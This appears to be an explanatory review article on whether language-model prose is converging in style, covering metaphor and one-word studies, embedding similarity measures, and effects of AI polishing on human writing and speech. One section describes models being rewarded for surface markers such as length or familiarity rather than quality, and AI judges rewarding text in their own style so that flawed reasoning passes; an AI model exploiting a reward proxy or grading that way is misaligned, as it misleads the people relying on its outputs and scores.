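# Does it matter that AI-generated text is converging on one style?

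## What is stylistic convergence, and why might anyone care?

Stylistic convergence occurs when a body of texts becomes less varied in style. The texts may come from one language model, several models, or people. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now write a good deal of what people read. Researchers disagree about how far the models' prose has converged and whether it matters.

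Asking models for a metaphor about time shows the effect. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for one 50 times each, and the largest group of answers compared time to a river. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) put nearly the same request to 15 newer models, and 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers used a river. The request doesn't call for a river, and a few answers used a candle or a glacier instead. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so this example shows more convergence than is typical.

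### Style and content

Style is a text's wording, sentence shapes, structure and tone. Content is the claim, idea or plan it conveys. "Time is a river that carries us all" and "Like a river, time never runs backwards" express a shared idea in different styles. "Time is a silent river" and "Time is a patient sculptor" express different ideas in the same style. The river metaphor is therefore shared content, although people often cite it in complaints about style.

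Style and ideas can converge independently. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a review of research on variation in model output, separates how models express ideas from which ideas they produce. It cites work in which stories with quite different wording reused the same plot elements. Style can also converge while ideas stay varied, for example when people ask a model to polish a finished text without changing its argument. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) links the spread of such writing assistants to a decline in linguistic diversity.

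Style and content don't separate cleanly, though. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers train these models, gives two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation. The blunt one recommends some practice and some sleep. The warm one recommends much the same but also suggests choosing one or two points for the audience to remember, so the advice changes along with the tone. Lambert thinks style and information are intertwined, and that critics who dismiss a change as "just style" underrate it. Anyone who claims that only a text's style has changed therefore has to check the content separately.

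### Where convergence can happen

Convergence within one model means that the model gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same request. In the extreme case, which researchers call mode collapse, the model keeps giving one answer even though many good ones exist. The repetition is visible only to someone who sees many answers, such as a teacher whose thirty pupils all ask the same chatbot the same question.

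Convergence across models means different systems give similar answers, even when rival companies built them. Jiang and colleagues asked models for a short description of a line of iPhone cases, and both DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". If this overlap is common, a user gains little variety by switching suppliers, and a developer gains little by combining several models.

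The third level is what people themselves write and say. People paste in a model's text or accept its edits, and they may also imitate its style. Morteza Dehghani, a professor at the University of Southern California, says in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* that even people who do not use the models start to write more like them, because they want to sound as influential. The article also mentions research that found words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", turning up more often in everyday conversation.

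Measuring how varied one model's writing is does not show whether different models write alike. If one model always answers "river" when asked for a metaphor and another always answers "candle", neither is varied, but their answers never match. If both draw on the same wide range of metaphors, each is varied, but a reader could not tell them apart. Results about models also don't show whether the text people produce with them is converging, because people can dilute a model's habits by rewriting its drafts or spread them by copying.

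### How a model comes to write as it does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers train it on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the draw involves chance, the same prompt can yield different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up.

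The same probabilities can be used to calculate perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is for a model. Perplexity is *e* raised to the negative average of the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token. If the model gave every token a one-in-two chance, the text's perplexity would be 2; at one in fifty, it would be 50. Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so a page of contract language may have low perplexity for one model and high perplexity for another. Dhingra notes that researchers often associate low perplexity with recognisably AI-like prose, which is smooth on the surface and repetitive in structure.

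A model that has had only this training is called a base model, and it only continues text. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name, then went on to write about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, supplied the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

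Post-training turns a base model into such an assistant, usually through a combination of methods. In one of these, supervised fine-tuning, the model is still trained to predict the next token, but only on well-made examples of questions and answers. It learns the format of a reply from these examples.

Preference optimization works on whole answers. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. From many such choices developers usually train a reward model, which is a language model refitted to output a single number, *r*, for any answer. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, ties these numbers to the choices as follows:

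P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When the scores are equal, raters should prefer A half the time. A lead of 1 for A raises this to about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 to about 88 per cent. These percentages depend only on the gap between the scores. Training adjusts the reward model until its gaps fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the raters' pairs. For mathematics and code, developers often use an automatic check instead of human taste, since a program can compare the final answer with the right one.

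Any score that training pushes a model to raise is a reward signal. Lambert calls it "at best a proxy objective", because it stands in for what people want and can diverge from it. For example, many raters like long answers, which can seem more thorough on a quick reading, so training on their choices tends to make models wordy, even for people who want one line.

An AI judge is a language model that takes instructions and one or more answers, written by models or people, and returns a score or picks a winner. Developers use AI judges in place of human raters in training, and also in testing, where some public chatbot rankings are based on their verdicts. Automatic checks can catch a judge's mistakes on arithmetic or computer programs, but not on subjective tasks such as writing a short story, a lesson or policy advice, where the judge's verdict may be the only one anyone looks at.

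### Four positions on whether it matters

The most relaxed view is that convergence is cosmetic, since every tool has a default look and most people are content with it. A 2024 post on Computational Complexity, a blog on theoretical computer science, compares AI style to Microsoft Word's settings, which anyone could change and most people left alone. The writer is uneasy about losing a personal voice but admits to not resisting the AI in that same post. From the New World's *ai writing is morally superior* presents the shared style as a gain. On its account, established media outlets owed their position to styles that were hard to copy, not to being more truthful, so giving everyone a good style removes an unfair advantage. If convergence is cosmetic, the range of ideas should hold steady while the range of styles shrinks. Readers should reach the same decisions from uniform text as from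 varied text, and lose nothing they used to learn from a writer's manner. Asking for a different style should bring the variety back without changing the substance.

Others take convergence as a symptom of faulty training. There are many good metaphors for time, and a reward that tracked what people value would score them about equally, so training would have no reason to settle on one. If a model still settles on one, it is probably being rewarded for something other than quality, such as length, tidy lists, a confident tone, or familiarity. Raters tend to prefer familiar text even when a less familiar text is equally good (typicality bias). In the extreme case, called reward-signal collapse, the reward responds to surface markers and no longer separates outputs by what people value. The same signal shapes answers on teaching and policy, where no program checks the work, so a fault that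 is harmless when it produces a dull metaphor would do damage there. If this view is right, a base model should be clearly more varied than the assistant built from it; if both were equally uniform, the original training text would be the more likely cause. Adding the favoured markers to a poor answer should also raise its score, and late in training, scores should keep rising after careful human readers have stopped seeing any improvement.

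Another worry is that people will encounter a narrower range of ideas. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) put this most strongly in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*. A few similar models now produce text for hundreds of millions of people, who adopt its framings and reasoning along with its wording. Groups whose members think differently can solve problems that a group of the most able individuals cannot, so a society may lose something even while each of its members writes better. The new text then becomes training data for the next models, which narrows the range again. Sourati and colleagues grant that variety makes coordination harder, and that a standard language can reduce bias against people who speak a non-standard dialect. If they are right about the danger, people who work with AI should produce a less varied pool of ideas than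 people who work without it, even when the ideas are compared separately from their wording. Groups that draw on the narrower pool should also find fewer solutions, or make the same mistakes together.

The last position concerns grading. A judge that resembles the model whose work it grades will tend to find that work predictable, and may reward it for that. A flaw in the reasoning can then pass because the prose is in a style the judge favours. Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges misses a certain kind of flaw one time in five. If their errors are independent, all three miss it less than once in a hundred times. If their errors coincide completely, all three miss it one time in five, which is no better than using one judge. If this position is right, such judges should score models that resemble them higher than human experts do, and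 make their mistakes on the same items more often than chance predicts. Rewriting a flawed text in the favoured style should also raise its grade without fixing the flaw. In partial support, The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports that the German researcher Christoph Heilig found that OpenAI's GPT models consistently gave higher ratings to "pseudo-literary" nonsense. This is evidence that the models favour a certain style, but it does not establish that judges favour text because it resembles their own.

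The claims about the reward, the ideas and the judges are independent. A model trained on a faultless reward could give ten thousand café owners the single best plan for a café. The training would have worked, but the cafés would all be the same. A reward based only on length would be a bad failure, but if people used the resulting model only to lengthen their own letters, their ideas would stay as varied as before. Judges could share a blind spot that came from the web text they were all trained on rather than from the reward. And a faulty reward could produce flaws that a judge with different training would spot at once.

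The cosmetic view is harder to defend, because it holds only if all of these claims are false. It may still be right about some kinds of work and wrong about others. Dhingra argues that the value of variation depends on the task, so ten people who ask for the capital of France should get the same answer, but ten who ask for a plot for a novel should get different ones.

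## How alike is AI text, and compared with what?

To show that models write too much alike, a researcher needs a way to measure similarity and an estimate of how similar good answers to the same request would be anyway. Most of the dispute over Jiang and colleagues' results concerns the second requirement.

### Two measures of sameness

The usual measure is embedding similarity. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers that works like an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Its developers train it so that texts with related meanings get arrows pointing in nearly the same direction. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

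cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides out the lengths of the arrows. In two dimensions, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Fifty answers to one request make 1,225 pairs, and researchers usually report the average cosine over all of them.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between the vectors that represent two texts, but people often read it as the percentage of text they share. The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity* reported a similarity of 0.82 between two models as "82 percent overlap". A cosine of 0.82 is an angle of about 35 degrees, and two answers can be that close without sharing a sentence. Topic, language, length and tone all affect the score, as well as the idea.

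The other measure is the effective number of ideas. To calculate it, someone sorts the answers by idea and works out the share, *p*, that each idea takes. The Shannon entropy of these shares, −Σ *p* ln *p*, is 0 when all the answers express one idea and grows as they spread out. Raising *e* to the entropy gives the effective number of ideas. Suppose 80 per cent of answers compare time to a river, 10 per cent to a thief and 10 per cent to a candle. The river adds 0.8 × 0.223, or 0.179, to the entropy, and the thief and the candle add 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.230, each. The total is 0.639, and *e* to the power 0.639 is about 1.9, so these answers are slightly less varied than if they were split evenly between two ideas. If the three ideas had equal shares, the effective number would be exactly 3.

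The number of effective ideas depends on how finely the sorter groups the answers. If the sorter splits the river answers equally between rivers that carry people along and rivers that never run backwards, the same pool has 3.3 effective ideas.

### The Hivemind measurements

Jiang and colleagues drew their requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They filtered it down to about 26,000 requests that allow many good answers, and people checked that 100 of them were open-ended. The team tested more than 70 models on these 100 requests and reported detailed results for 25 models. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1.0, sampling only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90 per cent of the probability.

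For each request, the average similarity among a single model's 50 answers was calculated, and it exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of model-request pairs. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers matched word for word. Two models asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Both belong to the Qwen family, so this match is weaker evidence of similarity between rival companies' models than the iPhone phrases shared by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o.

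The team also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request, picked the 50 most alike and counted how many models had written them. The count averaged about 8, whereas it would be 1 if each model's answers closely resembled only that model's other answers.

As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues paired answers at random from the whole collection. All of those pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2, far below 0.8.

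### A harder comparison

Schaeffer and colleagues objected in September 2026 to using random pairs as the reference. Random pairs mostly answer different requests, so one text might introduce an invented religion while the other explains what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that, whoever wrote them, because they share a topic and a language.

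Schaeffer and colleagues got the answers of 43 models from Jiang and colleagues and analyzed 50 of the requests. Answers to unrelated requests had a median similarity of about 0.11, in line with the original result. They then looked for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river of time and a thief who steals hours. For all 50 requests, an algorithm grouped the answers by their position in the embedding space, and pairs from different groups had a median similarity of 0.72. This method is partly circular because the grouping and the similarity score use the same vectors, so for 15 requests they had Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, read the answers and name the core idea of each. Pairs with different ideas then had a median similarity of 0.70. Most of the increase from 0.11 to 0.8 therefore comes from answering the same request.

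In one run, Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method designed to increase variety, and 61.2 per cent of pairs of answers to the same request still exceeded 0.8. Among the pairs with different ideas, 20 per cent exceeded 0.8 under Claude's labels and 32 per cent under the algorithm's groups. Pairs of the models' answers therefore exceeded the threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The ordinary settings gave figures at least as high, so the choice of run does not inflate this ratio.

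An excess of that size is worth explaining, but it doesn't support conclusions about particular answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tested how well cosine similarity separates pairs that express the same idea from pairs that don't. Given one pair of each kind, the same-idea pair has the higher cosine about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Their stricter baseline also has a weakness, as they acknowledge, because models wrote every answer used to compute it. If models share a style that makes different ideas score as more similar, that style has raised the baseline, and the comparison understates the convergence. They could test this only for answers on different topics. Two answers to different requests had a median similarity of 0.111 when the same model wrote both and 0.109 when different models did. A model's own style therefore barely affects the score when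 the topics differ, but whether it does when the topic is the same remains unknown. The result suggests that embedding scores mostly reflect what a text is about and are weak evidence about its style.

If the 25 models were interchangeable, a random draw of 50 answers would include about 22 of them, since each model would have about a 12.5 per cent chance of being missed. The 50 most similar answers came from 8 models, which is closer to the number expected if each model's answers resembled only its own than it is to 22. Those 50 answers are not a random draw, so 22 is only a rough guide, but the count gives little support to the idea that the models are indistinguishable.

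### One river and a long tail

Jiang and colleagues described the metaphors about time as forming two clusters, a large one around the river and a smaller one around a weaver, and The Decoder repeated this. The description came from a plot that reduces the embeddings to two dimensions. When Schaeffer and colleagues redrew the plot from the 43 models' answers, the two dimensions kept only about 18 per cent of the variation.

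They also had Claude Fable 5 record what each answer compares time to. In their own collection of answers from newer models, the river appeared in 80.5 per cent, a sculptor in 18.4 per cent, a pickpocket in 16.4 per cent and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. Some answers contained several comparisons. In the 2,150 answers from the older models, the river appeared in 90.2 per cent, a thief in 4.5 per cent and anything to do with weaving in 3.3 per cent. A second copy of the model, which saw only the text of the answers, agreed with the first about the main comparison in all 100 of the newer answers it checked and in 96 of 100 older ones.

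The answers therefore consist of one dominant metaphor and a long tail of others. Much of the tail comes from five of the 15 newer models, which often listed several metaphors when asked for one. Of the 37 comparisons in that collection, 26 never appeared as a model's only answer. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1 per cent used the river, and the effective number of comparisons was 1.9, the same as in the worked example above. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that "two clusters" misdescribes the answers, without claiming that they are diverse.

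Answers on most other topics were more varied. In samples of 100 answers per topic, the most common idea accounted for 68 per cent of the metaphors about time and about 72 per cent of those about change, but only 24 per cent for hope and 23 per cent for nature. The effective number of ideas ranged from 1.6 for change to 4.9 for nature. Those figures leave out any idea with fewer than ten answers, so they understate the variety that rare ideas add.

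Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify creative expression, and that embedding similarity may miss some of the variation in creative answers. The similarity figures themselves are not in doubt. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 within the newer models they tested, so similarity had not fallen in the later generation.

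### How alike are people?

Whether a set of answers is homogeneous depends on what it is compared with, and the natural comparison is what people would have written. Jiang and colleagues gathered 31,250 human ratings of the models' answers, but no answers by people. Without human answers, we can't tell whether models that keep choosing the river as a metaphor for time have lost their range or are copying a human habit that dates back to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot on three prompts, but they suspected that chatbots had written most of the submissions and did not use them as a baseline.

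Other teams have since compared models with people on other prompts. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations in which volunteers replied to one another's requests. They chose 390 requests across 13 languages, most with about three human replies, and had 23 open-weight models (which anyone can download) answer each one 50 times. They used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues, so the scores are on the same scale. But because the requests differ, small differences between the rows mean little.

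| Pair of answers | Similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated requests | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, different people | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same request, models expressing different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, different models | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same request, different models | 0.71 to 0.82 | Jiang and colleagues |
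| Same request, same model again | 0.81 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, same model again | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

The human figure supports the complaint about random pairs. People who answer the same request already score 0.66, so the rise from 0.11 to 0.75 comes mostly from sharing a request. But the complaint doesn't explain all of the similarity, because different models still score 0.09 higher than different people.

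The gap grows to 0.20 when one model's repeated answers replace the answers from different models. That comparison is less even, since a person can't answer the same question afresh 50 times. Davey and colleagues defend it on the practical grounds that most people hear from many other people but may all consult the same model.

The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the people's 585, which complicates the comparison. To check the effect of length, and to compare answers without embeddings, the team split them into overlapping four-character strings and divided the number of strings found in both answers by the number found in either. The overlap was 27.5 per cent for one model's repeated answers and 13.3 per cent for different people's answers. Cutting every answer to its first 500 characters barely changed the difference. This is the study's closest measure of wording, and the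 difference is in the same direction as with the embeddings. But the team did not repeat either check for different models against different people, so length may account for some of the 0.09.

Low similarity can be a sign of gibberish as well as of healthy variety. Of the 253 pairs of models, eight were no more alike than people were, and each of those pairs included a very small model whose text became incoherent outside English. Across the rest of the data, the better a model translated into a language, the more uniform its answers in that language tended to be.

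In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) gave people and models the same metaphor tasks, although the benchmark prompt was not about time. They collected metaphors from native and non-native speakers of English. They then wrote a persona for each participant, with details such as age, education and first language, and had three models write as those people. Every simulated pool was less varied than every human pool, including the pool from people who had taken their ideas from an AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most varied of the three models in the main test, reached 75.3 per cent of the variety of people working without AI. Some participants may have secretly used a chatbot, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected in their pilot, but that would probably have made the human pool more uniform, so it is unlikely to explain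 the gap.

Fiction shows the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compares human stories with those of ten models, using human judges and three automated methods. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human stories, especially when the same model wrote them. The strongest commercial models could produce stories that resembled human ones, but their stories lacked the variety of human stories, which a reader couldn't notice from a single story. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett also found that models' answers on standard creativity tests were more alike than people's. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), the difference held after they controlled for the structure of the responses.

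### Counting single words

Every measure so far leaves room for argument about what counts as similar. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids most of this ambiguity by asking models for one word at a time, so a program can check whether two answers are identical. The October 2026 version covers 105 models from more than twenty developers, up from 44 models in an earlier version. Each model received 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each.

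Oak made up 95 per cent of the trees in the answers. When the request was for any English word, 46 per cent of answers were "serendipity". In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 per cent of the total. Models from major developers were at least as uniform as the full set, so the small and unusual models on the list did not cause the uniformity.

Parikh also scored each model on how surprising its answers were, given the other models' answers. The score is −log₂ of the share of other models' answers that match, averaged over a model's answers. An answer that half of the others give scores 1 bit, and an answer that one in eight give scores 3 bits. Scores differed considerably between models, but models that avoided the most common answer mostly gave the same second choice. Tesla made up 95 per cent of the inventors named other than Edison, and broccoli made up 83 per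 cent of the vegetables named other than carrots.

People have favourites too. Psychologists have long asked students to list members of a category, and results from about 2004 give the share of students who put each item first. Parikh could compare the models with these students in 20 categories. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them, with the top answer averaging 69 per cent for the models and 36 per cent for the students. Only 31 per cent of the students put oak first when listing trees. Orange was the first fruit listed by 14 per cent of the students, but it made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

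Those figures mix repetition within each model with similarity between models, because each model answered eight times and each student counted once. Parikh therefore counted only each model's most common answer in the 14 categories with full data on the students. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students.

The comparison with the students is loose, because they wrote lists and the models gave single answers. The students were also a narrow group, American undergraduates from one period. A broader group would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap. The question about countries, one of the two exceptions, shows why. Sixty-six per cent of the students named the United States, where they lived, and people elsewhere would presumably have named their own countries. The models named the United States twice in 820 answers, and their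 answers were spread over Japan, France and Canada.

The census is the clearest evidence that different models make the same choices, but also the narrowest. One-word answers have no sentence shape, structure or tone, so the census only measures content. It also isn't clear that oak is a poor answer, since a person who wants the name of a tree loses nothing by getting the usual one. The result matters more if models also make the same choices when people want something different from what everyone else has, and the evidence for that comes from the metaphors and stories.

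### What a sound measurement would need

The most useful addition would be human answers to the same requests the models received. Three per request is too few to show the range of unusual answers people give. The writers would need the same length limit as the models, and they would have to work without chatbots, which now requires supervision or some record of how they wrote the text. The fair comparison is one answer per person against one answer per model. Repeated answers from a single model should have a separate figure, because they show what happens when a whole class or office uses the same system.

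Researchers would also have to check their measure against human judgement. Schaeffer and colleagues point to an earlier test by Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant, in which embedding similarity was the best automatic measure of variety in content but still did worse than human raters. It did even worse when the researchers held variety of form constant, so part of its apparent success at measuring content came from differences in wording. Nobody has repeated the test with current embedding models and a large set of real requests, so a threshold such as 0.8 is still a convention.

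Average similarity isn't enough to show how varied the answers are, even with a better measure. A mean similarity of 0.8 might come from a thousand paraphrases of one idea, or from one dominant idea with dozens of rare alternatives. The share of answers that use the most common idea and the effective number of ideas distinguish these cases, provided that the sorter divides people's and models' answers into ideas equally finely. The requests need to cover many topics in several wordings, since a study that asked only about time would exaggerate the problem and, as Schaeffer and colleagues found, rewording a request can change the measured variety. Model settings can also affect the result. When Parikh switched off step-by-step reasoning in the 25 models that allowed it, 22 became less conventional.

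The similarity scores for open-ended requests don't measure style separately from content, because the writers in those studies chose what to say as well as how to say it. To test style alone, a researcher could give people and models the same notes, with the facts and argument fixed, ask each for a page of prose, and have readers judge how alike the pages are in wording, sentence structure and organization.

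## If only the style of human writing changes, is anything lost?

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026), Sourati and colleagues examined what happens to people's writing when a model polishes it. Across three studies and seven datasets, with more than 880,000 texts, they looked at whether writing has become more uniform and how much a text still reveals about its author.

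### What polishing changes

The team took 1,000 short stories from Reddit and 1,000 abstracts of computer-science papers, all from before ChatGPT's release. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote each text in response to neutral requests such as "Rephrase the following text". These models date from 2022 to 2024, so the results may not hold for the assistants people use now.

The team gave each text a complexity score, averaged from five measures. These include the share of its words that are distinct, the number of words it uses only once, and the distance between grammatically linked words. They report that the variance of the scores fell by 21 to 50 per cent after rewriting. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so the standard deviation, which is closer to what most people mean by spread, fell by only about 11 to 29 per cent.

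With the two main prompts, variance fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, prompt and type of text, and ten of those falls were statistically significant. The smallest of the ten was closer to 18 per cent than to 21. In the other combination, where Llama 3 improved the grammar of abstracts, variance rose by 23 per cent, though that rise was not significant in the main test. The score also measures only complexity, which is just one part of style, so two texts with the same score can still differ in phrasing and tone.

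To check that the meaning had survived, the team compared the embeddings of each original and its rewrite, and 87 per cent of the similarity scores exceeded 0.95. Four of the researchers also read 20 pairs of Reddit stories and gave them an average score of 2.97 out of 3, where 3 meant that only minor details differed. Both checks measure whether the gist is the same. In one sample story, a narrator strapped to a chair can still twist from side to side. When the prompt asked for an academic style, GPT-3.5 wrote that "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained". The information is much the same, but the tone is now clinical. The example is extreme because the prompt asked for a change of register, but it shows how much a check for gist can miss.

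### Has human writing changed since ChatGPT?

Sourati and colleagues also followed three kinds of writing from January 2018: 318,490 Reddit stories, 80,238 abstracts, and 379,583 articles from Patch, a network of local news sites in the United States. The Patch articles run to November 2023 and the rest to November 2024. For each month the team calculated the variance of the complexity measures, then fitted this model:

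variance = a + b × (time) + c × (1 after ChatGPT's launch, 0 before) + d × (time since launch) + error

A sudden change at the launch appears in c, and a change in the trend afterwards appears in d. In all three datasets, d was negative. The variance of abstracts was already falling, and after the launch it fell nearly three times as fast. The variance of Reddit stories had no clear trend before the launch and declined steadily after it. Patch's variance had been rising slightly, then dropped at the launch and gradually declined. Local reporters would have needed time to adopt ChatGPT, so a change at Patch itself may partly explain such an abrupt drop.

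The team then used a detection program to estimate the share of texts that a model had written each month. They tested whether adding this share to past variance improved forecasts of later variance (a Granger test). It did for abstracts and Reddit, but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile, because the test fitted 41 coefficients to 62 months of data. Even a solid result would not rule out a third cause, such as a change in who posts. According to the publisher's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (Nature Asia, 2026), models "are making writing styles more similar". The rewriting experiment supports that causal claim for texts that a model has polished, but the historical data show only that the two trends went together.

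Unscripted speech is better evidence of whether people have picked up the models' style, because nobody can paste a chatbot's answer into a live conversation. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected 22 million words from podcasts on science and technology, about half from before 2022 and half from after. They counted 20 words that models are known to overuse. On average, use of these words rose by about 23 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for their synonyms. Use of "surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, but "crucial" and "realm" became significantly rarer. "Align" rose by 37 per cent, perhaps because AI alignment had become a more common topic on technology podcasts. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI or ordinary language change caused the overall rise, since they couldn't observe how people would have spoken without ChatGPT.

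Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues tried to estimate this in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), and have since extended their data to April 2026. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, chosen because their use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's launch. They used this mix to estimate how often people would have used the favoured word if ChatGPT had never come out.

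The team applied this method to 737,083 hours of podcasts they had screened for spontaneous conversation. Between 13 and 18 months after the launch, "delve" appeared in 44 per cent more science and technology episodes than estimated. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favours most, 28 rose relative to their estimates, 13 of them by a statistically credible amount, and only two fell by a credible amount. When the team repeated the analysis with 28 false launch dates, all early enough to keep ChatGPT out of the comparison, the average change was close to zero. Ordinary drift is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise.

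The change was still small in everyday terms. In the podcasts Anderson and colleagues studied, "delve" rose from about three uses per million words to about four. But by the final six months of Yakura and colleagues' data, "delve" had fallen to 15 per cent below its estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent below in a sample from all categories. By then, OpenAI's newer models had mostly stopped overusing the word, and people had learned to associate it with AI. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed above their estimates.

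An experiment by the same team shows how such words could spread. Each of 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time, and only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. Yakura and colleagues describe the effect as similar in size to what other researchers have found when people pick up words from one another, but millions of people now talk to the same chatbot.

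The spread of a few words doesn't show that writing is becoming less varied. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) compared about 33,000 news articles from 2018 with about 29,000 from 2024. Words typical of models rose from 0.230 to 0.347 per cent of the text, but two of the three measures of vocabulary diversity barely changed, and the third rose. In a more recent project, two Harvard students compared ten years of human writing online with ChatGPT's answers. They found no sign of people's language moving towards the model's, according to Avi Blizovsky's Hebrew article *People Are Not Starting to Write Like ChatGPT* (2026).

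Fitterer and colleagues measured the variety of words within each article, while Sourati and colleagues measured how much texts differ from one another, so their results are compatible. In Sourati and colleagues' data, average complexity rose while the differences between texts shrank. A tool that replaces repeated words could enrich the vocabulary of every article and also make the articles more alike.

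In a review of the evidence, *Language models and language change*, Trott considers whether assistants tuned to each user could instead split the language into many private styles. Trott thinks most research so far supports convergence, though comparisons depend heavily on which people, models and prompts a researcher samples.

### The case that nothing important is lost

A reader who wants only the information in a text loses little if a model polishes it without changing the meaning. This argument supports light editing better than heavy use. Jared Perlo of NBC News, quoted in *AI is changing the style and substance of human writing, study finds*, reports on research in which people who relied heavily on models gave answers that differed in meaning from everyone else's. Some of that gap may reflect who chose to rely on the models. But someone who lets a model write most of an answer also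 lets it choose some of the content, so more than the style changes. This doesn't settle whether people's ideas then grow more alike.

Standardization has also helped readers in the past. Anderson and colleagues note that the printing press widened access to written literature and promoted a standard written language. Standard spelling lets readers recognize a word at a glance instead of sounding it out. House styles also make documents easier to use, since a doctor who knows where a journal puts its results can find them in seconds. A shared style could well improve abstracts, manuals and official letters. But the comparison is limited, because spelling rules leave writers free to choose their words, sentence structure and tone, while asking a model to polish a text hands it all of those choices.

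People who write in a second language have the most to gain. Yakura and colleagues cite research suggesting that models make it easier for them to communicate in formal English. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports a related experiment in which 60 Indian and 58 American participants wrote four short pieces in English. About half, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. Indian participants took 180 seconds on average with suggestions and 278 without, a saving of 35 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for Americans. Both groups made fewer grammatical errors with suggestions, but the drop was statistically significant only for the Americans. Nearly all the Indian participants reported speaking English, so people with a weaker command of the language might benefit more.

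A uniform style can also protect people. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that cues in a person's writing can help others spy on them or discriminate against them. An applicant whose English reveals a region or social class may welcome a tool that hides it. But the protection may not last. Yakura and colleagues warn that readers may come to associate words that models overuse with low skill or uncritical use of AI, which would create a new stigma for the people who depend most on the tools.

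Some writers are already avoiding the models' style. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a school for journalists, told Axios that he now avoids em dashes and worries that readers will take his prose for a machine's. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, studies this avoidance as a form of language change. Avoiding the models' style may slow convergence, but it also makes people give up words and punctuation they would otherwise have used.

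### What readers learn from style

Hiding a writer's background protects the writer by withholding information from the reader. Sourati and colleagues measured how much of this information disappears. They used texts by people whose traits they knew from other records: speeches in the US Congress for age, gender and party; students' essays for personality; Facebook posts for moral values; and reactions to news stories for empathy. They trained programs to predict the traits from the original texts, then ran the same programs on rewritten versions.

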